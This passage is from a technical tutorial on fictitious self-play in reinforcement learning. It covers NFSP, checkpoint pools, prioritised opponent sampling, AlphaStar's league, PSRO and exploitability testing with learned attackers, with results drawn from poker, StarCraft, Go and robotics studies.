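In Leduc, the memory held 2 million moves. After 20 million best-response moves, each one, old or new, would have a one in ten chance of being in the memory. The influence of new play shrinks as $1/n$, as in classical fictitious play.

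With a sliding window of the latest 2 million moves, an agent that stopped playing rock 2 million moves ago would have no rock in its average. The cycling of plain self-play could then return, though more slowly.

An intermediate option, which Heinrich and Silver call exponentially averaged reservoir sampling, works the same way until the probability of storing a new move falls to a set minimum. It then holds the probability there, so old play gradually fades. In their tests with exact computation, giving new responses a constant weight made exploitability level off rather than diverge. Smaller weights slowed early learning but led to lower final exploitability.

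### What NFSP achieved in poker

In Leduc, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06 with networks of a single hidden layer, about what the exact method achieves after 1,000 rounds. Larger networks did better. Heinrich and Silver then changed one component at a time. Learning diverged when the imitation memory used a sliding window, progress stalled when $\eta$ was raised to 0.5, and the exponential version of reservoir sampling gave noisy results.

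Heinrich and Silver also trained DQN agents directly against each other. The resulting strategies were highly exploitable, as expected, because DQN always picks the same action in the same situation. More surprisingly, the average of DQN's behaviour over training did not approach an equilibrium either. They attribute this to the agents only ever meeting each other's latest strategies, which made their experience narrow and prone to abrupt changes. In NFSP, the slowly changing average strategy shapes the training data. As in rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, averaging the moves afterwards did not achieve the same result as training against the average.

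The larger test was two-player limit Texas hold'em. NFSP received only the cards and the betting history, without the hand-made measures of card strength that other poker programs used. It lost to each of the top three programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 13.6 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand against Hyperborean, 17.4 against SmooCT and 52.1 against escabeche, each with an uncertainty of about 9. A player who always folds loses 750, and strong professionals win 40 to 60 in online games. The result was impressive for a system without expert knowledge, but it didn't set a record, and another group had essentially solved the game in 2015. The matches also don't measure exploitability, since none of the three programs had trained to beat NFSP.

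More recent evidence favours simpler methods over NFSP. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared NFSP and three other specialised algorithms with general-purpose ones such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which improves a policy in small steps. Their 7,000 training runs covered five games that were demanding but still small enough to measure exploitability exactly. The general-purpose algorithms trained by plain self-play, with a carefully tuned bonus for keeping the policy random. NFSP matched them in a few cases and usually did worse. The bonus probably helps by keeping the policy from shifting entirely to the latest best response, which dampens the cycling.

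Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Four of the five games are similar to each other, every run stopped at 10 million steps, and the only form of fictitious play tested was the original NFSP. Still, for anyone considering NFSP for a new game, it is worth also trying a well-tuned PPO agent, which is easier to build.

### Drawing whole policies from a checkpoint pool

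Instead of using an imitation network, the training program can store the past policies themselves. After learning each best response, it adds a frozen copy to a checkpoint pool. At the start of each game, it draws one policy from the opponent's pool, with equal probability for each, and uses that policy for the whole game. In Ding's pseudocode in *Reinforcement Learning*, this procedure differs from plain self-play only in how it chooses the opponent.

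Drawing one policy for the whole game reproduces the average exactly, as the coin toss did in the poker example. Drawing a new policy at every move gives the faulty state-by-state average, in which the player calls only half of all raises. This mistake is easy to make in code that runs many games in parallel, where each game needs to keep its own opponent until it ends.

Many pools used in practice follow fictitious play less closely. McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), in *FootsiesGym*, trained agents for a simple fighting game with a pool that held up to 16 copies of the policy. They saved a copy every 614,400 steps, or about 40 times in a run, and used reservoir sampling to decide which copies to keep. The agent played 80 per cent of its games against the current policy and the rest against the pool, favouring opponents it was losing to. The copies were snapshots of one continuously trained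 policy, not separately trained best responses. Such a setup is closer to self-play with some games against past policies than to fictitious play, and the convergence theorem does not cover it.

The best evidence comparing the two constructions comes from counterfactual regret minimisation, a related family of algorithms in which, again, only the average over all rounds converges to equilibrium. In *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Steinberger (2019) trained one set of networks and averaged them both ways, so any difference had to come from the averaging. Drawing a stored network for each game gave lower exploitability in Leduc than training an imitation network, and won the direct matches in a larger poker game. The imitation network's errors grew as the game went on. Its action probabilities differed from the exact average by a total of 0.012 at a player's first decision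 and 0.175 after five earlier actions. Later situations are rarer and more varied, so the network has fewer examples of each. The advantage of drawing stored networks was smaller in a variant of Leduc with more cards, possibly because small errors matter less there.

The stored networks also needed less space. In the larger game, they took up 120 MB of disk space, while the imitation network's memory needed about 25 GB per player. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) recommends storing the networks when they are small and there are not too many rounds. With large policies, such as those that process camera images, the stored networks could need more space than the memory.

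*DREAM* (2020) mentions the option of saving space by keeping only a random sample of the networks. Steinberger found that this made exploitability level off and oscillate, even with room for 1,000 networks. In a small pool, every replacement changes the average abruptly. Replacing one of 16 equally likely policies, for example, changes a sixteenth of the mixture, however long training has run. Pools of that size may still be useful for training, but they approximate the average only crudely.

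A frozen policy cannot forget, but an imitation network can lose old behaviour if its memory no longer contains it. The agent that trains against a pool of frozen policies is also a single network that can forget. With 100 policies in the pool, each appears in only 1 per cent of games, which may be too few for the agent to keep a specialised response to it.

With continuous actions, the pool of past policies is usually easier to use than an imitation network, because the old policies only need to be run, while the network has to represent their mixture. If half of the past best responses steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a network that outputs a single bell-shaped distribution may learn to steer straight into it. DQN is also hard to use with continuous actions, because it has to compare the values of all possible actions.

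NFSP can be adapted to continuous actions, though. Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, used it to train humanoid robots to box, with PPO for the best response. Their agents don't control the 29 joints directly. They choose points in a compact space of movements learned from recordings of humans, and a separate network turns each point into joint commands. The agents won 68.5 per cent of bouts against a fictitious self-play baseline and 76.2 per cent against plain self-play, both of which used the same movement space. They won every bout against self-play on the raw joints, but that result mostly reflects the movement space, since even plain self-play won 98.5 per cent of its bouts against that opponent. These figures come from 20 bouts per pairing and do not measure exploitability. (Anyone copying the settings should note that $\eta$ in *RoboStriker* is the probability of playing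 the average strategy, the reverse of NFSP.)

### Adding sub-models to prevent forgetting

Qin, Pang and Yu (2019), in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models*, tried to preserve past policies by freezing them while keeping the convenience of a single average policy. In each round, their agent trains a new sub-model against a pool of past opponents and then freezes it. A selector network chooses which sub-model acts in each situation. It learns from a reservoir of past games that records which sub-model was playing in each situation, so the recorded frequencies already weight each sub-model by how likely it is to reach that situation. Only the selector keeps changing, and it has the simpler task of choosing among existing policies.

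In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, this method learned faster than NFSP but ended up more exploitable. Its exploitability was about 0.08 after at most 5 million games, while NFSP levelled off at about 0.03 after 10 million. Qin and colleagues did not go beyond 50 sub-models, because the selector needs more data and a larger network as the number of choices grows.

Another test used a treasure-hunting game on a grid, with ten new adversaries trained against each finished agent. The expanding model lost slightly less than an ordinary network trained against the same kind of opponent pool. Both became harder to exploit as the pool grew, while the exploitability of a single network trained only against the latest opponent fluctuated. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the pool, with a small extra gain from the sub-models. In a simple strategy game, the differences were only one to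 three percentage points.

### Training from a fixed dataset

All of these methods assume that the agents can play as many games as they need. That is impractical without a good simulator, when every game takes time on a real robot or with a human opponent. In *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) run the whole loop on a fixed set of recorded games.

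The opponent in the recordings never changes, so Chen and colleagues imitate a changing opponent by reweighting the data. They weight each recorded move by the probability that the new opponent would have made the recorded opponent's moves up to that point, divided by the probability that the recorded opponent would make them. Suppose the recorded opponent chose rock 60 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 20 per cent each. To imitate an opponent who plays half rock and half paper, the program gives games against rock a weight of $0.5/0.6 \approx 0.83$, those against paper $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, and those against scissors zero. In longer games, these ratios multiply over the opponent's moves and can become extreme. To keep training stable, the program uses the weights to set how often it samples each move, instead of scaling the updates by them.

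Reweighting recorded data cannot add information that the data lack. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a rock-paper-scissors player has an extra move identical to rock, but the data include it only against scissors, so it appears to win every time. Ordinary Q-learning overvalued the move and produced a highly exploitable strategy. They avoided this with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare or absent in the data.

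One experiment tested the method on a robot arm that defends three baskets against a human throwing a ball. The dataset contained 50 expert games and 150 poor ones. The robot blocked 82 per cent of throws on average and 75 per cent at its weakest basket, compared with 68 and 40 per cent for conservative Q-learning alone. Self-play helped because it also improved the simulated thrower, so the robot trained against a better opponent than the one in the data. In the recordings, 28 per cent of throws missed all the baskets and few went to the middle one. The learned thrower missed only 4 per cent of the time and aimed at the middle twice as often. With only 20 throws per basket, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap at the weakest basket is large.

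The average block rate is a poor guide to how well an adaptive thrower would do. Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fixed dataset usually covers too little of a game to verify that a strategy is an equilibrium. Their method instead looks for the strategies most likely, given the data, to be close to an equilibrium. Being confident in a strategy still requires testing it in new games against opponents who are trying to win.

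### Choosing which policy to deploy

At the end of training, there are three candidates: the average strategy, a greedy version that always takes the average's most probable action, and the last best response. Heinrich and Silver tested all three in limit hold'em against SmooCT during training:

| Policy | Result against SmooCT, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | Covered by the convergence theorem |
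|---|---|---|
| Average strategy | about −50 | Yes, under the theorem's conditions |
| Greedy version of the average | about −20 | No |
| Last best response | mostly between −50 and 0, noisy | No |

The greedy version, which always takes the most probable action, beat the average strategy in these matches, probably because it avoids most of the average strategy's mistakes. An imitation network gives some probability to bad actions, partly through its own errors and partly because the best-response games in its memory include random exploratory moves.

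Always choosing the most probable action also makes the agent predictable. If an agent learns to play rock 34 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 33 per cent each, its exploitability is 0.01. The greedy version plays rock every time and has the maximum exploitability of 1. SmooCT was not training to exploit NFSP, so the matches could not reveal this kind of weakness. The greedy version is a reasonable choice against fixed opponents, or in games where equilibrium play doesn't need randomness, but the average policy is safer against an opponent who can study the agent.

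The last best response is the riskiest policy to deploy. It was trained only to beat the opponent's current average, and its results in hold'em rose and fell as training continued. Many users of a checkpoint pool still deploy it because the newest network is the obvious one to save. McDonald and colleagues, for example, evaluated the final checkpoint of each agent.

To deploy the average from a pool, the user draws one stored policy at random before each game. Chen and colleagues did this with the robot goalkeeper, keeping only policies from fixed intervals to save space. Within a single game, a random draw gives an opponent no more information than a perfect imitation network would, as Steinberger proved for his version. The user has to draw again for each game because an opponent who faces the same policy for a whole series can work out which one it is and exploit its weaknesses.

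## Choosing which past opponents to train against

Before each game, the training program draws an opponent from a checkpoint pool of past policies. The rule for this draw is the main design choice because it determines which of the agent's weaknesses opponents exploit during training. It also determines whether the convergence theorem for fictitious play still applies. The theorem requires drawing opponents uniformly from all past best responses, but large systems rarely do this because the agent would play most of its games against opponents it already beats.

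### What an even draw costs

The simplest alternative is to play only the latest opponent. This keeps the games close as long as both sides improve at a similar pace, but they may not. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained pairs of simulated four-legged robots to run past each other to goals on opposite sides of an arena. When each robot trained against the other's latest version, one got ahead early and the other never recovered. This is a different failure from the cycling in rock-paper-scissors. Drawing random old versions worked much better, presumably because a robot that had fallen behind still met opponents it could beat. (The theorem would not have covered this game under any drawing rule, because both robots lose 1,000 points if neither reaches its goal, so it isn't zero-sum.)

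Drawing opponents evenly from all past policies has the opposite problem, because it can spend most games on opponents the agent already beats. If the pool holds 100 policies and the agent almost always beats 80 of them, it learns very little from four games in five and meets the newest policy in only one game in 100. When the reward depends only on winning or losing, the variance of the result roughly measures how much the agent can learn from a game. For a win rate of $x$, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance is $x(1-x)$, which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0099 for an opponent the agent beats 99 per cent of the time. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds that games against opponents far above the agent's level also waste time.

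Easy games against past opponents are still useful because they show whether the agent has forgotten how to beat them. But as long as the agent keeps winning, it only needs to play these games occasionally.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) measured the trade-off while developing AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent. They compared four rules for choosing opponents, on one map with one pairing of the game's races. One rule, prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), favours opponents the agent loses to. The Elo ratings below come from games against a separate set of test agents, and a higher rating means more wins. The last column shows the agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions it beat least often, averaged over training.

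| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent trained against an even draw of past versions was rated nearly 400 points lower than the one trained against only the latest version. The latest-only agent was strong but prone to forgetting, and it typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its past versions. Training against a mix of the two kinds of opponent avoided both problems.

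### Favouring recent versions

The easiest way to mix current and past opponents is to give the latest version a fixed share of the games and divide the rest evenly among the older ones. *SkyNet* (2026), a system for the card game Skyjo, uses the current policy as the opponent in 70 per cent of games and draws evenly from the pool in the other 30. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* gives the latest checkpoint between 60 and 80 per cent.

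The skill-discovery system trained simulated robots for contests such as sumo, air hockey and boxing, then tested each final policy against its own checkpoints in 1,000 games per pairing. Each final policy won or drew more than half its games against every checkpoint. This is some evidence against severe forgetting, but the threshold is easy to meet, because both sides can pass it when there are many draws. Four people also played the sumo agent five times each and won two of the 20 games.

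Other rules reduce the share of old versions more gradually. Bansal and colleagues used a sampling window, which excludes versions from before a certain point in training. In the second half of training, *ShuttleArena* draws most opponents with linear weights, so the tenth checkpoint is ten times as likely to be chosen as the first. The table applies these rules to a pool of 100 policies. The last column assumes that the pool contains separately trained best responses that get ever closer to exact.

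| Rule | Share of newest policy | Share of oldest policy | Covered by the convergence theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 100% | 0% | No |
| 70% latest, the rest even | 70% | 0.3% | No |
| Even over the newer half | 2% | 0% | No |
| Linear weights | 2% | 0.02% | Yes |
| Even over all | 1% | 1% | Yes |

Linear weighting keeps the guarantee because it is a version of the update that Leslie and Collins studied. When the $n$th policy joins the pool, its share is

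$$\frac{n}{1+2+\dots+n} = \frac{2}{n+1},$$

and all the older policies keep their proportions to each other. These shares shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit, as the theorem requires. Linear weighting therefore reduces the influence of early, incompetent policies at no theoretical cost. (*ShuttleArena* itself is outside the theorem, because its pool holds snapshots of one continuously trained policy and it reserves some games for the newest checkpoints and for hand-written opponents.)

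If the latest version gets a fixed share of the games, the theorem no longer applies, and the consequences can be serious. One example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win with rock is worth 2 points and the past contains equal numbers of all three moves. If the latest policy plays rock and gets 70 per cent of the games, the agent faces 80 per cent rock, 10 per cent paper and 10 per cent scissors. Its best response is paper. The next is scissors, then rock again, and the cycle continues indefinitely, as in plain self-play. The average stays at one third of each move, so an opponent who always plays rock gains a third of a point a round, however long training lasts. With a share of 10 per cent, as in NFSP, the past would outweigh the latest move and break this cycle.

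Real training is less abrupt than in the example, because a neural network changes gradually and rarely reaches an exact best response. The example still shows that adding some old opponents to plain self-play does not necessarily make it fictitious play.

### Favouring opponents the agent loses to

A version's age is only a rough guide to how useful it is as an opponent. PFSP uses the agent's results instead. If the agent beats stored opponent $B$ with probability $x_B$, PFSP draws $B$ with probability

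$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C} f(x_C)},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The default weighting in AlphaStar was $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, the agent's failure rate raised to a power. A larger exponent $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest opponents.

Suppose the agent fails against three opponents at rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With an exponent of 1, the weights equal the failure rates, and because these add up to 1, they are also the selection probabilities. Many implementations also choose opponents uniformly at random in a small share of games. If that share is 10 per cent, the first opponent's probability is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1/3 \approx 0.12$. The table compares this with other weightings, all except the first with the same 10 per cent share.

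| Weighting | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.3 | Failure rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even draw | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Exponent ½ | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Exponent 1 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Exponent 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| $x(1-x)$ | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

With an exponent of 1, the agent loses about 45 per cent of its training games, compared with 33 per cent when every past opponent is equally likely to be chosen.

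The exponent matters more in a large pool. If 97 easy opponents, each with a failure rate of 0.01, joined the three above, they would still take up about half the games with an exponent of 1 and no even share, because there are so many of them. Raising the exponent to 2 would cut that to 2 per cent.

PFSP depends on estimated win rates, which change as the agent learns. If the agent has won every recorded game against an opponent, that opponent gets zero weight, and its estimated win rate may never be corrected if the agent later forgets how to beat it. Spreading a share of the games evenly across all opponents prevents this. Vinyals and colleagues used extra computers to keep re-estimating the win rates, while McDonald and colleagues periodically ran separate evaluation games. The estimates can also be noisy. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), an agent for a card game with chance and hidden information,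 uses the last 50 games against each opponent, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points in an even match.

*Alpha-Kitten* uses the weighting $x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. AlphaStar also used it for struggling agents, because a weak learner gains little from losing every game. However, this weighting is a problem for robustness because an opponent that beats the agent 98 per cent of the time gets the same low weight as one that loses 98 per cent of the time. The agent therefore seldom practises against the strategies that expose its weaknesses. *Alpha-Kitten* partly makes up for this by choosing opponents uniformly at random 30 per cent of the time.

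The convergence theorem for fictitious play doesn't cover PFSP, because the agent no longer trains against the average of past play. Vinyals and colleagues argue that PFSP's default weighting nevertheless gives the agent a better objective in games with many cycles. Fictitious play maximises the agent's average result against past opponents, so a rare counter-strategy has little effect even if it always beats the agent. In a pool of 100 opponents sampled equally often, one such opponent lowers the agent's overall win rate by at most one percentage point. PFSP comes closer to maximising the agent's worst result against any stored opponent. This objective is closer to low exploitability, but it covers only opponents already in the pool, and the argument doesn't prove that PFSP converges.

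### AlphaStar's league

A pool of the agent's past selves contains only strategies that the agent itself once used. AlphaStar therefore trained other agents to find its weaknesses, and added frozen copies of them to the same pool, called the league. For each of StarCraft's three races, it had three kinds of agent:

- One **main agent**, the one intended for use. It played 35 per cent of its games against current main agents and 50 per cent against the whole league by PFSP. The other 15 per cent went to past main agents it could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
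- One **main exploiter**, which tried to beat the current main agents. If it was winning less than 20 per cent of its games, it spent part of its time on their older versions until it improved.
- Two **league exploiters**, which used PFSP to look for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

A main exploiter joined the league once it beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or after a time limit. It then restarted from a policy trained to imitate human players, so that it would look for a new weakness. League exploiters restarted a quarter of the time.

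In the single-map experiments, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The combined gain of 284 points is about twice the 130-point difference between PFSP and sampling opponents uniformly, which suggests that which agents are in the pool can matter more than how the program samples from it.

Using the win rates among stored players, Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents mostly beat older ones, so their past versions alone would have provided few of the counter-strategies that make a pool useful.

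The full league took 44 days to train, with 32 specialised processors for each of the 12 agents. The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players on the official server. They played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such games don't measure how well the agents would cope with someone who played them repeatedly to look for weaknesses.

### Weights from solving the game among stored policies

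Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, calculate the probability of drawing each stored policy as an opponent instead of setting it by a fixed formula. The program plays every stored policy against every other and records the average results in a payoff table. It treats this table as a game in which each player chooses a stored policy, and computes a Nash equilibrium of that game. The agent then trains a best response to the equilibrium mixture, the program adds the new policy to the pool, and the process repeats.

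In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool starts with rock, the first response is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the next response is scissors. The pool now has all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no further response gains anything. PSRO solves the game exactly with three policies, whereas fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.20 after ten rounds.

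PSRO saves games by giving no weight to policies that are useless against the rest of the pool. A policy can regain its weight later, as rock did when scissors was added. Rudolph and colleagues note that the exploitability of PSRO's mixtures tends to zero if the best responses are exact. However, PSRO does not approximate the average strategy. With equal weights instead of equilibrium weights, it would be fictitious play again.

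Stopping PSRO early is risky because its mixture can be very poor before it converges. In the example, the second mixture was all paper, with an exploitability of 1, while the average in fictitious play at that stage was half rock and half paper, with an exploitability of 0.5. Bigger games can also require a very large number of rounds, each with a full reinforcement learning run.

Filling in the payoff table adds computation. A pool of 100 policies in a symmetric game has 4,950 pairings, so playing 1,000 games per pairing would take almost 5 million games. PFSP estimates only 100 numbers, the current agent's win rate against each stored policy.

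### Whether training needs a history at all

Several results from 2026 suggest that an agent may do just as well without past opponents. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, for example, agents that trained against the current policy did better than those that trained against earlier checkpoints. The test opponents were three simple programs: Random, which chooses any legal move; Greedy, which plays its weakest legal combination; and Smart, which follows hand-written strategic rules. Big 2 is a card game for four players, so an average player wins 25 per cent of games.

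| Test opponents | PPO, current policy | PPO, checkpoints | Monte Carlo Q, current policy | Monte Carlo Q, checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.1% | 88.7% | 80.5% | 75.4% |
| Greedy | 64.8% | 61.6% | 50.2% | 44.1% |
| Smart | 43.5% | 40.6% | 32.5% | 28.8% |

Monte Carlo Q learns the value of each action from the final scores of complete games. Training against the current policy gave better results in all six comparisons, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test games. For PPO, the gaps of 1.4, 3.2 and 2.9 points are at most 1.5 times the standard error from the test games, which doesn't include variation between training runs. The runs also took only 7 to 13 hours on a laptop, which leaves little time for cycles or forgetting to develop. The checkpoint agents played only earlier policies, whereas most practical systems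 would include the current one as well.

A third set of agents trained only against Smart. When trained with PPO, they won 37.8 per cent of their games against it, fewer than agents trained by either form of self-play. Training against a fixed opponent probably exposes agents to too narrow a range of positions, so variety in training can help even against a known opponent.

The 7,000 runs by Rudolph and colleagues are much stronger evidence, because the researchers measured exploitability exactly. They used a version of liar's dice, two versions of tic-tac-toe, and two versions of Hex on a small board. In the tic-tac-toe and Hex games, players can't see each other's moves. For each game, they tested seven algorithms with 50 settings each, using three random starts per setting, then reran the best five settings for each algorithm with ten new starts.

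PPO and two similar methods, trained by plain self-play with a bonus for randomness, were usually less exploitable than NFSP. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive. It did badly in three of the games, and in one version of Hex it found an equilibrium from only some random starts. Direct matches gave similar results. The table shows PPO's average score per game, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to move to an occupied cell loses the turn.

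| Game | PPO against NFSP | PPO against PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Hidden-move Hex | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Hidden-move Hex, abrupt | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Hidden-move tic-tac-toe | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Hidden-move tic-tac-toe, abrupt | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Neural networks may not be the only reason for NFSP's poor results, because slow averaging is a handicap even without them. Rudolph and colleagues also ran exact fictitious play, which has no learning error, on the four board games. After 512 rounds, its exploitability was still between 0.10 and 0.29 in three of them, while an exact form of counterfactual regret minimisation had reached about 0.001 or less.

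Theory gives no reason to expect the same success from plain self-play without a bonus. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) reviews results for a broad class of gradual learning rules in two-player zero-sum games. Under these rules, the average of play over time approaches equilibrium, but the current strategies can keep circling it forever. Training therefore has to either average over past play or damp the circling.

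Magnetic mirror descent, one of the two methods similar to PPO, shows how the damping works. Its update chooses the policy

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[q(a)] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t),$$

where $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term favours actions that score well. The second penalises distance from a reference policy $\rho$, which can simply choose every action with equal probability. The third limits how far the policy can move in one update (here $\eta$ is a step size, unrelated to the mixing parameter in NFSP).

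Suppose the opponent in ordinary rock-paper-scissors plays half rock and half paper. The exact best response is all paper, which has an exploitability of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, an even reference policy and no limit on the step, the update gives about 51 per cent paper, 31 per cent scissors and 19 per cent rock, with an exploitability of 0.32. The policy favours paper but still plays the other moves, so the opponent gains less from its next switch. The final policy can then be used by itself, without storing or imitating old ones.

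But the bonus pulls the policy towards equal probabilities, which are wrong in games like the one where a win with rock counts double. Many programs therefore reduce the bonus as training continues. It may also suppress actions that work only as part of a long sequence. In *FootsiesGym*, the fighting game that McDonald and colleagues studied, the most elaborate attack requires holding a button for 15 consecutive steps. A player acting at random would do this correctly about 0.001 per cent of the time. One group of PPO agents learned the attack briefly and then lost it, and the others hardly used it.

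### The case for keeping past opponents

The best argument for training against past opponents is that the studies that didn't do so either used small games or tested against opponents that were not looking for weaknesses. The games in Rudolph and colleagues' experiments end after a few moves, so an agent can stay fairly random without much harm and has few long-term skills to forget. A StarCraft game lasts thousands of steps, and random play is hopeless.

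The AlphaStar comparison is the clearest evidence of what a history adds in a game of that size. Training against only the latest version produced a rating of 1,519, compared with 1,540 for the mixture with PFSP, so ordinary test games would have shown little difference. But the lowest win rate against a past version was 46 per cent without a history and 71 per cent with one. AlphaStar's training already included a bonus for randomness and a penalty for straying from human play, and these did not prevent the forgetting. The bonus was not tuned for low exploitability, so a better-tuned one might have done more.

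*FootsiesGym* tests fairly directly how adding a pool affects PPO with a randomness bonus. McDonald and colleagues trained one group of PPO agents with a bonus that shrank to zero. A second group, the PFSP agents, had the same settings but played a fifth of their games against the small checkpoint pool described earlier, with a mild PFSP weighting (an exponent of ½). A third group used PPO with a constant bonus, and a fourth used EMAgnet, which keeps the policy close to a running average of its own earlier network weights. Each group had five agents, trained for 25 million steps.

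The PFSP agents had a positive average score against every other group over 2,400 games per pairing. McDonald and colleagues then trained three new opponents against each frozen agent to estimate its exploitability. The PFSP agents were exploited less than the EMAgnet agents, but the difference between PFSP and either form of PPO was not statistically significant. With five agents per group and only light tuning, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The PFSP agents' winning record is weak evidence of how exploitable they are, because EMAgnet beat both PPO groups in direct matches and was still the most heavily exploited group.

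Using past opponents in a fifth of the games therefore improved play and did no visible harm, but it did not measurably increase robustness. For a new game, a first step that takes little compute is to train PPO with a well-tuned bonus, save checkpoints, and play the final agent against all of them. If it loses to some of them, it has either forgotten something or cycled through strategies, and the obvious remedy is to add those versions to its training opponents. If it beats them all, it may still be easy to exploit, because none of them was trained to beat it.

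## Testing a trained agent with an attacker

The strongest test of a finished agent is a learned attacker, a new agent trained only to beat it. Agents from separate training runs are a weaker test. The agent's own checkpoints are the easiest opponents to obtain but the weakest test, because an agent can win more often against its past versions without getting harder to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that switches from rock to paper to scissors beats its previous version each time but remains just as easy to beat.

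### From checkpoints to a learned attacker

In cross-play among checkpoints, every saved version of the agent plays every other. This can reveal forgetting or cycling, but beating all the earlier versions is weak evidence that an agent will withstand a new attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, ran nine rounds in which KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned to resist an attacker and the attacker then learned to get past the new defence. The final version of KataGo beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. It lost 81 per cent of games to an attacker that had taken no part in those rounds and was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

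Agents from other training runs are less likely to share the agent's weaknesses, but they learned to play well in general, not to beat this particular agent. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) shows how much such an opponent can miss. An agent trained to play Leduc poker with a standard reinforcement learning method lost 0.72 points a game to a strategy close to equilibrium, but would have lost about 2.39 to a best-responding opponent. It was slightly more exploitable than a player who picks actions at random.

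The tester trains an attacker by freezing the agent's policy and running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the other side. This is the best-response step of FSP against a fixed opponent. The attacker should face exactly what users will deploy. If they will deploy the average strategy from a checkpoint pool, the program also has to draw a new stored policy for each game during the attack.

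### Why the result is only a lower bound

Exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, and a learned attacker $\hat\nu$ is rarely that good. Its average gain therefore cannot exceed the true figure:

$$v - V(\mu,\hat\nu) \;\le\; v - \min_{\nu} V(\mu,\nu) = \text{exploitability}(\mu).$$

If the attacker wins clearly, the agent has a weakness at least that large. If the attacker fails, the agent may be robust, or the attack may have been poor, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. A weak attacker makes any policy look safe. (In games with unequal roles, the value $v$ is often unknown. The tester can then attack both players' policies and add the attackers' average scores, because $v$ cancels.)

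Timbers and colleagues measured the shortfall in a simplified version of no-limit Texas hold'em, using opponents whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. They compared their learned attacker with local best response, an older attack built on hand-written poker knowledge. The figures are in big blinds per game, summed over both seats.

| Frozen policy | Exact value | Learned attacker | Local best response |
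|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned attacker found only 69 per cent of the exploitability of a player who always calls, and the older method found only 65 per cent of a random player's. Both results are still lower bounds on exploitability, so a tester can run several kinds of attack and keep the largest result. The attacker must follow the rules of the game. This study's attacker uses a tree search that can query the frozen policy, but it has to infer the hidden cards from the agent's play. If it could see them, it might win more than any legal opponent could, and its score would no longer be a lower bound.

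The measured gap grows with the attacker's budget. Suppose, for example, that a frozen agent plays ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors and chooses evenly at random, with two exceptions. If the opponent opens with rock twice, the agent plays rock in the third round. If the opponent's first six moves are scissors, paper, scissors, rock, rock, paper, the agent plays rock in the last four rounds. An attacker that exploits the first weakness gains one point a match, or 0.1 a round. One that exploits the second gains 0.4 a round, which is the agent's true exploitability.

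Suppose an attacker tries random openings and perfectly exploits any weakness it finds. One opening in nine starts with two rocks, but only one in 729 matches the six-move sequence.

| Training matches | Chance of finding the larger weakness | Average measured exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.07 |
| 100 | 13% | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 0.32 |
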